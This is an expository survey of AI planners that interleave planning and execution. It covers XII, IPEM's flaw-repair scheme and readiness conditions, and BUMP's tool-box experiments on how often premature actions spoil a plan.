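# Interleaving planning and execution: software agents that act before their plan is complete

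## Why a planner may have to act before its plan is finished

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and works out which actions to perform and in what order. Most planners complete the plan before executing any of it. Some execute actions while the plan still has gaps, because they can learn the facts needed to fill those gaps only by acting. Researchers call this alternation between extending a plan and executing parts of it interleaving.

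The best-known interleaving planners controlled softbots (software robots), which are programs that pursue a user's goals by issuing commands to an operating system or network services and reading the replies. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one such planner, XII, which ran ordinary Unix commands while it was still planning. A softbot working in a file system starts with almost none of the facts it might need, but it can get nearly any of them by running a single command.

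### States, actions and partial plans

A state is a set of facts, such as that the file paper.tex is in the directory /tex. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects. Causal effects change the world outside the agent, as moving a file does, while observational effects change only what the agent knows. The Unix command ls, which lists the files in a directory, is a sensing action, one that a planner includes for its observational effects. Golden and colleagues define ls for XII with four preconditions: the agent must be running a particular command shell, be in the directory, have permission to read it and know its path. By running ls, the agent learns the name and path of every file there.

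Suppose a user wants a listing of /papers and a word count for paper.tex in /tex, and the shell is in neither directory. Planners of XII's family work backwards from the goals. For the listing, the planner adds ls, and because ls needs the shell to be in /papers, it then adds cd /papers. It also adds a causal link, which records that cd /papers supplies a condition that ls needs. For the word count it adds wc paper.tex and, assuming that wc also has to run in the file's directory, cd /tex, with a second causal link. The plan now has four steps, and its only ordering requirement is that each cd comes before the command that needs it.

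This plan can go wrong if cd /tex runs between cd /papers and ls, because the user then gets a listing of the wrong directory. If step P supplies condition Q to step C, a step T is a threat to that link when T makes Q false and the ordering so far allows T to fall between P and C. The usual repair is an ordering constraint that puts T before P or after C. Putting cd /tex after ls gives the sequence cd /papers, ls, cd /tex, wc. If cd /tex goes before cd /papers instead, the planner must also put wc before cd /papers so that it runs while the shell is still in /tex, which gives cd /tex, wc, cd /papers, ls. Both sequences work, and the planner had no reason to choose between them until the threat appeared. Postponing choices until something forces them is called least commitment.

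A partial-order plan of this kind consists of steps, ordering constraints on them, and causal links. Planning begins with two dummy steps, one whose effects are the facts of the initial state and one whose preconditions are the goals. The planner then repeatedly picks an unsupported precondition, finds or adds a step to supply it, and uses ordering constraints to remove any threats to the causal links. It stops when every precondition has a causal link and no link is threatened. Until then the plan is partial, and each remaining problem is called a flaw. XII follows the interleaving method of IPEM, a 1988 system that also treats each action not yet executed as a flaw.

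### Why absence stops meaning falsehood

Classical planners assume that they have perfect knowledge and that planning ends before acting starts. The second assumption depends on the first. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins break perfect knowledge down into full knowledge of the initial conditions, a predictable outcome for every action, and no source of change other than the planner's own actions. Under these conditions the world is wholly predictable, so the planner would gain no information by acting early.

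A planner with complete information can also make the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from its model as false. This works for three toy blocks on a table, where the full list of facts takes a line or two, but it fails in a file system. For example, given the goal of printing every file in /papers, a classical planner replaces "every" with one subgoal for each file in its model. If the model contains only a.dvi and b.dvi but the directory also holds a third file, the third file stays unprinted and the plan still counts as correct. A softbot that has just started up may have no files in its model, so it has no subgoals and can report success without printing anything.

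Golden and colleagues therefore built XII on the open-world assumption, under which a fact absent from the model is unknown. A statement can now be true, false or unknown, and the agent has to record falsehoods explicitly. But it cannot record every file name that is not in /tex, because there are infinitely many. XII instead stores local closed world information, which records that the agent knows every true fact of a given kind, such as every file in one directory. The agent normally gets this information by executing a command, typically ls -a.

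A planner does not always need the information it is missing. The command `chmod g+r *` makes every file in the current directory readable by the user's group, whatever the files are. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, use the term conformant planning for finding plans that succeed in every possible state without any sensing. In one of their examples, an instrument may or may not be sterile, and testing it could be difficult but sterilising it is simple. A softbot told to move whichever file contains the word "theorem" cannot avoid sensing in this way, because it has to find the file first.

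### Preparing for every answer, guessing, or finding out

When the missing fact matters, a planner has three broad options. It can write a contingent plan, with a branch for each possible sensing result. It can assume a default value and plan as though that value were certain. Or it can interleave planning and execution, carrying out the plan through the sensing action and planning the rest once it has the result.

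A planner can use a default in place of a fact it doesn't know. If paper.tex is usually in /tex, the planner assumes that it is there and carries on. Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini, in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, point out that a default lets the planner complete more of the plan before execution, and so detect problems beyond the point where it would otherwise have stopped to sense. However, the plan may fail when the agent runs it.

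A contingent plan avoids the guess. Pryor and Collins give the example of a driver who plans to take one avenue and, if it is blocked, use another. Their planner, Cassandra, represents this choice as an explicit decision step, with the precondition that the agent knows which case it is in. Cassandra plans sensing actions to satisfy that precondition as it would for any other subgoal, so it also checks that the steps needed for sensing do not interfere with the rest of the plan. The finished plan is meant to reach the goal in any of the foreseen cases.

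A complete plan may have to cover too many cases. Pryor and Collins use "contingency" to mean one combination of outcomes for all the uncertainties that affect the plan. With n independent yes-or-no unknowns, there are up to 2^n contingencies, which is 1,024 for ten unknowns and 1,048,576 for twenty. Unknowns with more than two values increase the number further. Cassandra's plan for opening a combination safe has one branch for every possible combination, so a lock that takes three numbers from 0 to 99 would require a million branches. If the purpose of opening the safe is to pay for an evening out, every branch also repeats the same visit to a restaurant and the same film.

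2^n is an upper limit, and some of the growth comes from how particular planners store their plans. Suppose each of ten files may need its permissions changed before printing. A plan whose branches rejoin after each test needs only ten small forks in a row. Cassandra could not merge branches this way. According to the Cassandra paper, another contingency planner, C-Buridan, could merge them, but its action descriptions contained no variables, which removes the hard part of matching one branch with another.

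Merging would not make a contingent plan that depends on ls workable. If the planner had a list of k names that might appear in the directory, there would be 2^k possible listings, but in practice it has no such list. The command may return any number of names, and the planner has seen none of them before. Cassandra needs all possible outcomes specified beforehand. A programmer would handle this by writing a loop over the returned names, but Cassandra's plans consist of steps and branches, with no loops.

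Interleaving makes the problem much smaller. To print everything in /papers, XII plans an ls -a and executes it, then plans to print each file it has found and executes that plan. If the directory holds two files, XII plans for only those two, not for every set of files the directory might have held. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring*, which introduced IPEM, Ambros-Ingerson and Steel note that some problems may even be unsolvable without interleaving, because the agent's description of the world may lack information that a complete plan requires.

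### What planning ahead can prevent

An advantage of contingent planning is that it can foresee a disaster before the agent acts. Pryor and Collins give the example of someone who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves the umbrella at home. Once it starts to rain, further planning cannot make the umbrella available. A planner that had considered the possibility of rain in advance would have packed it.

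Causal links show why the same thing can happen in a file system. Suppose a user wants to free some disk space and also wants a word count of `draft.tex`. The command `rm draft.tex` serves the first goal. A planner that considers both goals before acting will find that `rm` threatens a condition `wc` needs, that the file exists, and will put `wc` first. A planner that runs `rm` before looking at the second goal finds the threat too late to repair it by reordering the steps, because `rm` has already run. Krebsbach and colleagues call an early step that interferes with a goal not yet considered a premature action. In their experiments, a simulated robot bolted a tool box shut with a wrench that still had to go inside it.

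Researchers on both sides accept that some settings call for full planning in advance. Swartout, in *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, records the view that medical and military systems cannot proceed blindly and hope to recover from blunders, even though the exact state of the world is usually unknowable. Smith and Weld think contingency planning makes most sense where sensing uses few resources and other actions use many or are dangerous. Golden and colleagues concede that enumerating the alternatives is appropriate in critical domains with irreversible actions, but they chose interleaving because enumeration increases planning time exponentially.

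A contingent plan also covers only the uncertainties that someone listed in advance, and only the outcomes listed for each. Pryor and Collins acknowledge this limit and describe their planner, Cassandra, as too slow to be of practical use. They are still wary of interleaving. Cassandra would not have to plan for cases that never arise, but it might miss interference between steps before a sensing action and steps after it. They add that sensing actions can also change the world, so executing one before a workable plan exists could make the goal unreachable.

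### Before 1988

The idea of acting on an incomplete plan is nearly as old as the field. PLANEX, from 1971, executed plans made by the early planner STRIPS on a mobile robot and could respond to unexpected results, but it started with a complete plan. Sacerdoti's *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a version of STRIPS that planned in outline first and then added detail level by level. In a passage quoted by Ambros-Ingerson and Steel, Sacerdoti argued against solving an entire problem in full detail in the real world, because each operation has too many likely outcomes. He suggested planning some steps in detail, executing some of them, and repeating this until the agent reached its goal. Four years later, Drew McDermott's NASL combined planning and action in one program. Liu (1999) credits it with interleaving the two, where planning meant breaking tasks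 into subtasks. Murdock (1997) describes NASL as the interpreter for a language that could express both facts about a domain and general strategy, such as rules for ordering subtasks. Contingent planning is about as old, since the earliest system on Smith and Weld's list, Warplan-C, dates from 1976. Even so, Ambros-Ingerson and Steel wrote in 1988 that very few planning systems executed their plans at all.

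People often act on partial plans. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a traveller from Trento to Canberra who books the long flight and sets off before deciding where to eat in Milan airport or how to find the bus in Sydney. The traveller needs only to be confident of filling in those steps on the way. The paper's general rule is that a plan can stay partial as long as the possible mistakes are not serious enough to justify the modelling, information gathering and thorough planning needed to avoid them. This seems right for lunch in Milan. The rule is harder to apply to rm, the Unix command that deletes files, because the harm done by a wrong deletion depends on goals that the planner has not yet examined. An agent that interleaves planning and execution therefore needs a way to tell which actions are safe to execute while the rest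 of the plan is still unknown.

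## IPEM (1988): execution as one of the repairs to a partial plan

IPEM (Integrated Planning, Execution and Monitoring) has an explicit list of conditions that an action must meet before it can run. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel wrote it in Prolog at the University of Essex.

IPEM pairs each type of flaw with one or more fixes. It finds the flaws in the current plan, picks one, applies a fix and checks the plan again. When the flaw is an action that is ready but has not yet run, the fix is to run it. IPEM therefore has no separate planning and execution phases. It chooses between adding a step and running one the same way it chooses which of two preconditions to work on.

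For this to work, the plan must reflect the current state of the world, so the effects of its dummy first step, BEGIN, change as new observations come in. The dummy last step, END, holds the goals. IPEM assumes that every fact on its list is true, but not that the list is complete. It also allows for changes in the world during planning, actions that fail or only partly succeed, and effects that arrive late.

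### The flaws and their fixes

IPEM has eight types of flaw. The table lists the first seven in the order in which Ambros-Ingerson and Steel set IPEM to handle them. Their published order omits the eighth, the redundant action. They call causal links "ranges".

| Flaw | What is wrong or unfinished | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported link | The plan relies on a current fact that has stopped being true | Remove the link |
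| Unextended link | An earlier step, or the world as it now stands, already supplies the condition | Move the start of the link back to the earlier supplier |
| Timed-out action | An action has run and IPEM expects no more effects from it | Remove the action and its links |
| Unresolved conflict | A step threatens a causal link | Order the step before the supplier or after the consumer |
| Unsupported precondition | An action needs a condition that has no causal link | Link it to a step already in the plan, or add a new step |
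| Unexpanded action | The plan contains an action in outline only | Replace it with more detailed steps |
| Unexecuted action | An action is ready to run | Run it |
| Redundant action | An action supplies nothing that the plan uses | Remove it |

Ambros-Ingerson and Steel kept each fix small and relied on sequences of fixes for larger repairs. For example, when IPEM removes an unsupported link, the action that depended on it then has an unsupported precondition. IPEM fixes this new flaw in the usual way, perhaps by finding another current fact that satisfies the precondition.

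The order in which IPEM handles the first three flaws also matters. Removing a timed-out action deletes every link that starts from it, including links for effects that did happen. IPEM deals with unextended links first, so it moves the links for any observed effects back to BEGIN before it removes the action. Only the preconditions that relied on effects that never appeared become unsupported, and IPEM plans for those again.

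### When an action is ready to run

An action is ready when it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It is primitive, meaning that the program can carry it out directly, and it is not END.
2. Every one of its preconditions has a causal link from BEGIN, and the fact behind each link is still true.
3. It comes immediately after an executed action. BEGIN counts as executed.
4. It has no part in an unresolved conflict.
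5. No earlier action that is still running could undo one of its effects.

If the plan is cd /papers, ls, cd /tex, wc, then only cd /papers is ready at the start. The ls command has to wait because its link comes from cd /papers, so IPEM has only predicted that the shell will be in /papers. The cd /tex command could run from any directory, but it comes after ls, which has not run. Once cd /papers has run and IPEM has observed the new directory, IPEM moves the start of the link back to BEGIN, and ls becomes ready.

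The last condition matters because IPEM can start an action before the previous one has finished. For example, IPEM must not start a command that saves a new file in a directory while an earlier command is still emptying that directory.

To run an action, IPEM orders all parallel actions after it, calls the procedure attached to it and marks it as executed. The action then stays in the plan until it times out. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel chose not to add its expected effects to BEGIN, because BEGIN should hold only facts about the present. An action's effects are predictions both before it starts and while it is running, so IPEM can reason about links and conflicts the same way in both cases.

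Later planners adapted these conditions. *Details of the CFOR Planner* (Gratch, 2002) describes a system that adopts IPEM's basic approach but has six conditions of its own. CFOR keeps outline tasks in the plan after breaking them down, so it also checks that the preconditions hold for any outline task above the action that has not yet started. It is less strict in other ways. IPEM protects all of an action's effects from actions that are still running, while CFOR protects only the effects that supply a precondition somewhere in the plan. Gratch's list also has no counterpart to IPEM's rule against running an action that is part of an unresolved conflict.

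### Why execution comes last

A scheduler chooses which flaw to fix next. Within each type, it picks the flaw that looks hardest to fix, such as one with a single possible fix, and then the fix that adds the fewest constraints to the plan. Unexecuted actions come last in the default order, so IPEM runs an action only when it has no other repair to make.

This order protects goals that the readiness conditions do not. In the earlier example, the user wants both disk space and a word count of draft.tex. If IPEM has planned rm draft.tex but has not started on the word count, rm meets all five conditions, since it is primitive, the file exists, nothing has to come before it, and there is no conflict because wc is not yet in the plan. But the word count is still an unsupported precondition of END, and that flaw ranks above an unexecuted action. IPEM therefore adds wc first, with a causal link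 recording that wc needs the file to exist. Because rm threatens this link, IPEM puts it after wc.

Users can change this safeguard, however, by giving the scheduler heuristics for their own domains. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel present the order only as the one they used in their runs. Someone who wanted a robot to respond quickly might rank execution higher, and IPEM would then run rm as soon as it was ready, even if it had not yet looked at the second goal.

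### Dinner with Sandy

In Ambros-Ingerson and Steel's example of a plan that depends on a missing fact, a host is planning a dinner with a guest called Sandy. The host needs to have food that Sandy likes but doesn't know what that is, and the answer affects the choice of restaurant, what to wear and whether to book. One way to find out is to ask. Guessing, and replanning if the guess was wrong, could be "harmful to our relationship with Sandy".

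In TWEAK, the planner whose representation IPEM extends, a variable left open in an action's effects can take any value. This causes a problem if asking is represented in the obvious way, as an action ASK with the effect "Sandy likes thing", where "thing" is a variable. The planner could set "thing" to steak and produce a plan that counts as correct, even though it can't choose Sandy's answer.

Ambros-Ingerson and Steel therefore reserved a special type of variable, the Ivar, for the results of information-gathering actions. IPEM may match an Ivar with another variable but not with a constant, such as "steak". If fixing a flaw would require matching an Ivar with a constant, the scheduler puts the flaw on hold.

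The dinner problem then goes as follows:

1. The goal is to have dinner with Sandy, so IPEM adds the action DINE. This needs the host to have a meal and Sandy to like it.
2. IPEM adds GET meal, an outline action, to supply the meal. It also adds ASK to supply the fact that Sandy likes it. The variable "meal" now has to match the Ivar "thing".
3. GET meal still needs expanding into detailed steps. But every expansion available to IPEM is for a particular food, so choosing one would give "thing" a value. IPEM puts this flaw on hold.
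4. The only flaw left that is not on hold is that ASK has not run. IPEM runs it and orders GET meal after it.
5. The answer comes back, and "Sandy likes fondue" joins the list of current facts. DINE can now take this condition from BEGIN instead of from ASK, so IPEM moves the link.
6. That move breaks the match between "meal" and "thing" and sets "meal" to fondue. IPEM can now expand GET fondue and plan the rest of the evening.

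IPEM plans everything that does not depend on an answer before asking for it. Gratch credits IPEM with run-time variables, which stand for values the planner does not yet have. In CFOR, a command with a missing value waits until another command supplies that value, so the planner can order a chain of commands by itself.

### Repairing a plan while the world changes

The paper's other worked example concerns unexpected events. A robot has to put block a on block c, and put any block from one group on any block from another. The first plan is to move a from b to c and, in parallel, u onto r1.

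Before the robot starts, a baby puts block d on r1. The plan relied on r1 being clear, so IPEM removes that link, finds that r2 is clear and uses r2 instead. The baby then moves a on top of u. This breaks two links, because a is no longer on b and u is no longer clear. IPEM updates the position of a. Moving a to c will clear u, so IPEM orders that move first.

The robot picks up a, which makes u clear, and IPEM records that part of the action as a success. The robot then bumps into d and r1, and the action times out without putting a on c. IPEM removes the failed action and, because d is now on c, adds two new actions to reach the same goal. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel point out that a second robot arm could have started moving u before the first action timed out, because u was already clear.

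The evidence for IPEM consists of demonstrations like these. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel report that they tested it on numerous examples in various domains and found it reliable and robust, but they give no success rates, timings or comparisons with other planners. The blocks example is also a fairly easy test of recovery, because the robot can undo everything the baby does by moving blocks again. It doesn't show how IPEM would cope after deleting a file that it later needed.

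The paper calls IPEM's ability to replan "seriously limited by its locality". It does not explain this further, but the blocks example suggests that each repair deals with one broken part of the plan. IPEM replaces r1 with r2 because r2 is available, without checking whether a completely different plan would now be better.

### Backtracking after an action has run

When a choice leads to a dead end, IPEM usually backtracks chronologically. It undoes the most recent choice, tries an alternative, and goes further back if that fails too. This works as long as the choices exist only in the plan. IPEM can remove a planned step or reverse an ordering constraint, but it cannot backtrack over an action it has already run, or over an unexpected event that has made one of its facts false.

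Ambros-Ingerson and Steel describe two ways to continue when backtracking reaches such a point. IPEM can skip it, since it offers no alternative, and go back to an earlier choice that still has options. Or it can discard the whole plan and start again with the same goals from the current state of the world. They find starting again more appealing because it is simpler. In either case, IPEM tries every available repair to the current plan before it backtracks.

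Skipping back can also miss an option that has become usable since IPEM rejected it. For example, if IPEM rejected a route because a door was locked and someone has since unlocked it, backtracking moves on to the remaining options and can miss that route.

CFOR, by contrast, locks an action into the plan when the action starts. It records which planning decisions depend on which others, so it can withdraw an early decision and leave unrelated later ones in place. If the planner withdraws the decision that introduced an action that has already started, the action stays, because, as Gratch puts it, "one can not undo the past". This keeps the plan's history accurate but does not reverse the action's effects.

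Ambros-Ingerson and Steel argue that IPEM is complete, meaning that it will find a plan whenever one exists, as long as nothing unexpected happens. TWEAK has two types of repair that IPEM lacks, but they argue that IPEM can reach the same plans by choosing the right supplier for each condition and the right value for each variable in the first place. This probably requires more backtracking.

They drop the claim once unexpected events or failed actions are possible, because completeness is then "ill defined". After an event, a plan that would have worked at the start may no longer work, and an unsolvable problem may become solvable, so it is unclear which plans a complete planner would have to find. An agent's own successful actions can cause a similar problem if it cannot reverse them, an issue Golden and colleagues later raised for XII.

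### What the readiness conditions leave unprotected

The five readiness conditions cover current facts and the steps and links already in the plan, so they cannot protect a goal for which IPEM has not yet added any steps or links. Running actions last helps because IPEM has to work on its goals first, but when IPEM puts a flaw on hold to wait for information, part of a goal stays unplanned while actions run.

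Suppose a user wants to print whichever file contains the word "theorem" and to delete draft.tex. The shell is already in the right directory. A planner using IPEM's rules would add grep to search the files, with an Ivar standing for the name it returns, and a command to print that file. The print command needs the file to exist, but linking this condition to any particular file would give the Ivar a value, so the planner puts the flaw on hold.

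Two actions are now ready to run, grep and rm draft.tex. Each has only one fix, so the default preference for flaws with fewer fixes does not determine which runs first. If grep runs first and returns draft.tex, the planner links the file's existence to the print command, finds that rm threatens the link and puts rm last. If rm runs first, the file is gone before grep can search it. A user could add a heuristic that always runs grep first, but the published rules do not require one.

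A causal link for the unknown file would not have prevented this either. TWEAK treats a step as a conflict if it might undo a protected condition, while IPEM does so only if the condition undone is definitely the protected one. The unknown file may or may not be draft.tex, so IPEM would not count rm as a conflict. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel say that the two definitions give different results only when a plan is complete except for unknown values in some action's effects. This exception is minor in ordinary planning, but it covers many plans that are waiting for a sensing result.

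CFOR can also add a goal during a run when certain conditions come true, and by then it may already have run an action that makes the goal harder to reach. No ordering of the existing flaws can prevent this, because the goal did not exist yet. CFOR's six conditions also don't account for goals that have no steps yet. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel did not measure how often early actions cause such harm, but Krebsbach and colleagues later did so for a similar policy of planning as far as possible before acting.

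## BUMP (1990–1992): how often acting early spoils the plan

Krebsbach and colleagues measured how often early execution spoils a plan by running BUMP, a planner that controlled a simulated robot, on every version of one small task. In 1990, Olawsky and Gini had described two ways for BUMP to switch from planning to execution. Krebsbach and colleagues published their comparison of the two in 1992.

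When BUMP lacks a fact, it can use a default or sense the fact. To sense it, BUMP adds a sensing action to the plan, plans for that action's preconditions, and defers whatever depends on the result.

### The tool-box task

The robot is in a room with three open tool boxes, s, t and u. It has to close each box and bolt it shut with a particular bolt, which starts inside that box. The bolts have sizes 4, 5 and 6, and each needs a wrench of the same size. Each of the three wrenches may be in any of the boxes. The robot has a tool belt that can hold any number of bolts and wrenches.

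The robot knows from the start where every bolt and wrench is. It may not know a bolt's size, in which case it doesn't know which wrench the bolt needs. A sensor can read the size as a number from 1 to 10, and in these experiments the reading is always right.

Suppose the robot bolts box s shut and then reads the bolt for u, which is size 6. If the size-6 wrench is in s, bolting s was a premature action, because it locked away a tool the robot needs. The robot knew where the wrench was but had no reason to take it out until it read the bolt.

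Krebsbach and colleagues counted a run as a success only if BUMP never had to undo an action it had taken too early. A run counted as a failure even if the robot could have unbolted the box and carried on.

This measure counts only harm, so it misses risky actions that happened to turn out well. If the robot bolts s without knowing which wrenches it will need later, and those wrenches happen to be elsewhere, the run counts as a success. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a stricter standard for agents built on language models. They call an action premature if the agent takes it before establishing the facts the task requires, even if the action turns out to be correct. Some of BUMP's successes would probably fail that test.

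### Two rules for when to stop planning

Under the first rule, Stop and Execute, BUMP stops planning as soon as it reaches a goal that depends on something it has to sense. It executes the sensing action and every step the plan places before it, then resumes planning.

Under the second rule, Continue Elsewhere, BUMP sets that goal aside and works on the others. It starts executing only when it has planned or deferred every goal, and it pauses after each sensing action to complete a deferred goal. IPEM's default order, which leaves unexecuted actions until last, has much the same effect. Pryor and Collins say that XII and another planner, Sage, also execute steps only when they can do no further planning.

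The two rules can produce different results even when the missing fact has nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose BUMP takes the boxes in the order s, u, t and doesn't know the size of the bolt for u. The wrench for t is in s. Under Stop and Execute, BUMP plans to bolt s, reaches u and stops to sense. If the plan has the robot bolt s before sensing, the robot shuts the wrench for t inside s. BUMP had all the facts it needed to avoid this but had not yet planned for t. Under Continue Elsewhere, it would have planned for t before executing anything, and the robot could have taken the wrench out before closing s.

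### What the runs showed

Three wrenches in three boxes give 27 possible placements. BUMP can take the three goals in six orders, and there are eight patterns of known and unknown bolt sizes. Together these make 1,296 problems for each control rule. The runs cover every combination, so the percentages for this task have no sampling error.

The table gives the results for Stop and Execute. The last column comes from separate experiments in which the robot could undo premature actions and continue, and every action counted as one.

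| Unknown bolt sizes | Average success | Best goal order | Worst goal order | Average number of actions, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 63% | 23.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 63% | 37% | 27.2 |
| 3 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 30.8 |

Goal order matters a great deal with one or two unknown sizes, because BUMP's success rate depends on how many of them belong to goals other than the first. BUMP always succeeds if none do, succeeds in 17 of the 27 placements (63%) if one does, and succeeds in 10 (37%) if two do. It therefore does as well with two unknowns when it takes one of them first as with a single unknown that it leaves until later.

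An unknown size in the first goal does no harm because the robot reads that bolt's size before closing any boxes. Krebsbach and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the goals that involve unknown information, and they found that this also helped under Continue Elsewhere. Sensing early is also risky, because the robot may have to take other actions before it can use the sensor, and any of those could be premature. In most of their cases, the benefit of planning with more information outweighed this risk.

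When the robot could recover from its mistakes, three unknowns raised the average number of actions by half, from 20.5 to 30.8. At least three of the extra actions were sensor readings. The best goal order was slightly different here. With two unknowns, BUMP needed the fewest actions (26.1) when it took one unknown first and the other last, compared with 26.4 when it took both first and 29.1 when it started with the known goal. After further runs with four boxes, Krebsbach and colleagues proposed putting one unknown first, one last and any others straight after the first.

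Continue Elsewhere did better than Stop and Execute with one unknown. With two it usually did worse, though with the best goal order it succeeded in 67% of cases, against 63% for Stop and Execute. With three it did much worse, succeeding in 22% of cases against 37% for Stop and Execute. Pryor and Collins conclude from this work that neither strategy had a clear advantage.

### Why planning further ahead can hurt

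When one fact is unknown, Continue Elsewhere lets BUMP plan most of the task using facts it already has. BUMP can detect that a later goal requires a wrench from an earlier box and reorder the steps before the robot moves.

With three unknowns, BUMP has no information about which wrench any of the boxes needs. It can still plan much of the task, but it has little basis for choosing which box to close last or which wrenches to take out first. Krebsbach and colleagues attribute the drop in success to these ordering decisions becoming more arbitrary and the robot then acting on them. Under Stop and Execute, BUMP gets its first reading sooner, so it makes fewer of these decisions without information.

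A success rate of 22% is poor, because a robot that takes no precautions would do as well. Such a robot reads the bolt for s, fetches the right wrench and bolts the box, then does the same for t and u. It never takes out a wrench that it doesn't need immediately. The wrench for s can be anywhere, because all the boxes are still open when the robot needs it. The wrench for t must not be in s, which is true in two thirds of placements. The wrench for u must be in u, which is true in one third. The robot therefore succeeds in 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the placements, or 6 out of 27, which is about 22%. The match may be a coincidence, since BUMP's plans did not have to follow this sequence. Even so, the extra planning under Continue Elsewhere left BUMP no more successful than a robot that never looks beyond the current box.

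This result matters for planners such as IPEM, which follow much the same policy.

### When a guess beats a perfect sensor

The success rates also help determine when BUMP should assume a bolt's size instead of sensing it. Suppose all three sizes are unknown and the sensor is always right. If BUMP senses all three, its best success rate is 0.37. If it instead assumes a default size for one bolt and senses the other two, it plans as though only two sizes were unknown, and its best rate in that case is 0.67.

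The default may be wrong, however, and Krebsbach and colleagues count that as a failure too. If the default is right with probability r, the overall success rate is r × 0.67. Guessing is therefore better when

r × 0.67 > 0.37, which means r > 0.37 / 0.67, or about 0.55.

A guess that is right 55% of the time can thus do as well as a perfect sensor. The guess is available before BUMP starts planning, while the sensor reading comes only after the robot has begun to act. That reliability still requires some knowledge about the bolts, because a random choice among ten sizes would be right only 10% of the time.

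The threshold is higher for a second default, which raises the best success rate from 0.67 to 1.0 and so is worth taking only if its own reliability is above 0.67. A third default can't help when the sensor is perfect, because BUMP already succeeds every time with one unknown if it takes that goal first. When the sensor is less reliable, a default can be less reliable too and still be worth taking. If each reading is right 80% of the time, the first default is worth taking at a reliability of 0.44, the second at 0.54 and the third at 0.80.

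These thresholds treat every failure as equally bad. With a default that is right 60% of the time, about 40 of 100 runs fail because the default is wrong and another 20 because of premature actions, which leaves 40 successes. If BUMP senses everything, 37 runs succeed and the other 63 fail because of premature actions. The totals are close, but one kind of failure may be much easier to fix than the other. A robot that has brought the wrong wrench might only need to fetch another one.

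Krebsbach and colleagues therefore also looked at expected cost, for a robot that can detect a mistake and try something else. With one unknown, for example, the robot might try a default, then the sensor if the default fails, and then ask a person for help. If the default is right with probability r and the sensor with probability s, the expected cost is

r × C(default) + (1 − r) × s × C(default, sensor) + (1 − r) × (1 − s) × C(default, sensor, person),

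where each C is the total cost when the robot ends up using the methods in the brackets. There are five such formulas for one unknown, and the robot should use the strategy with the lowest result.

The method soon becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. For n unknowns, the time needed to calculate the expected cost of one strategy that uses all three methods is proportional to n × 3^n, which is 81 for three unknowns and 590,490 for ten. The planner would have to compare many strategies, and the amount of cost data it needs also grows exponentially. Krebsbach and colleagues concluded that a planner would need heuristics for all but the smallest problems.

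### Sense Before Closing and its price

Krebsbach and colleagues prevented premature actions in the tool-box task with a simple rule called Sense Before Closing, which places every sensing action in the plan before every closing action. By the time the robot closes its first box, it knows the size of every bolt and can take out all the wrenches it will need.

The rule saves the robot from unbolting and rebolting boxes but adds trips between them. In the worst case, the robot has to visit every box twice, once to read the bolt and once to close the box, where a single visit might have been enough. Krebsbach and colleagues say that whether this is worthwhile depends on the domain, and they describe the extra burden as often severe.

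A similar rule that puts all searching before all deleting would also protect the softbot that had to print the "theorem" file and delete draft.tex, because grep would run before rm. Confining early steps to sensing is a more general idea, but it raises further problems because a sensing action may itself need preparation that changes the world.

Some recent planners wait for sensing only before certain actions. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, tested such a rule on simulated maintenance and delivery missions at a Moon base. Their robot carries out reversible actions on the planner's assumptions, but before an irreversible action it uses sensing to confirm every precondition it does not already know to be true. In 21,000 trials with accurate observations, it took no hazardous actions, while a robot that always acted on assumptions took a hazardous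 action in 7% of those trials. In separate, more detailed simulations, the median run under the selective rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot had to verify preconditions before every action.

That study addresses a different hazard from BUMP's. Huang and colleagues guard against taking an irreversible action when its preconditions are false, such as removing a module from a live power unit without approval. They assume that an irreversible action with true preconditions leaves the goal within reach. In the tool-box task, however, the preconditions for bolting s can all be true while the size-6 wrench is still inside. If the robot could never unbolt a box, checking those preconditions would not prevent it from losing the wrench unless they included a condition that the box contain nothing the robot will need.

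### What the tool boxes leave out

The tool-box task has no deadline, so BUMP gains only information from starting early. When time is short, acting early can also give the planner more time to plan. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* with a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes, but the planner needs eight minutes to finish the train plan. The taxi plan is equally likely to need four or eight minutes of planning, and has an even chance of failing because paying the driver takes too long.

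If the planner has to finish before the traveller sets off, its best option is to work on the taxi plan, which succeeds only with good luck on both counts, a probability of 0.25. If it can act early, it spends four minutes on the taxi plan. If that doesn't produce a workable plan, it puts the traveller on the train and continues planning during the journey. The train has a 0.8 chance of stopping at the right terminal, so the success rate rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Elboher and colleagues note that acting early also rules out other plans, and that this risk is greatest when the agent can't reverse its actions.

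Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, tested this approach on simulated logistics robots. Their planner starts an action early only if it estimates that doing so will raise the chance of success by more than a set threshold. When computing was slow relative to the deadlines, it solved more problems than a version that had to finish planning before acting, but its lead shrank as computing speed increased. Coles and colleagues think that a planner with enough time could do better by waiting, because an early action may turn out to be a poor choice. Their results and BUMP's suggest that the value of acting early depends on what the planner could gain by waiting. BUMP could not learn the bolt sizes by waiting, while a planner in a fully known world can improve its plan by planning for longer.

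Premature actions are harder to prevent in file systems than in the tool boxes. BUMP has at most three unknown facts and knows the single goal each one belongs to. Krebsbach and colleagues point out that their advice on goal order depends on this knowledge. A softbot asked to print every file in a directory can't list its unknowns in advance. Sensing everything first may not be practical either. According to *The XII Planner*, which describes a planner for Unix, the work spent on redundant sensing is potentially unbounded, because meeting the preconditions of a sensing action can require any amount of planning.

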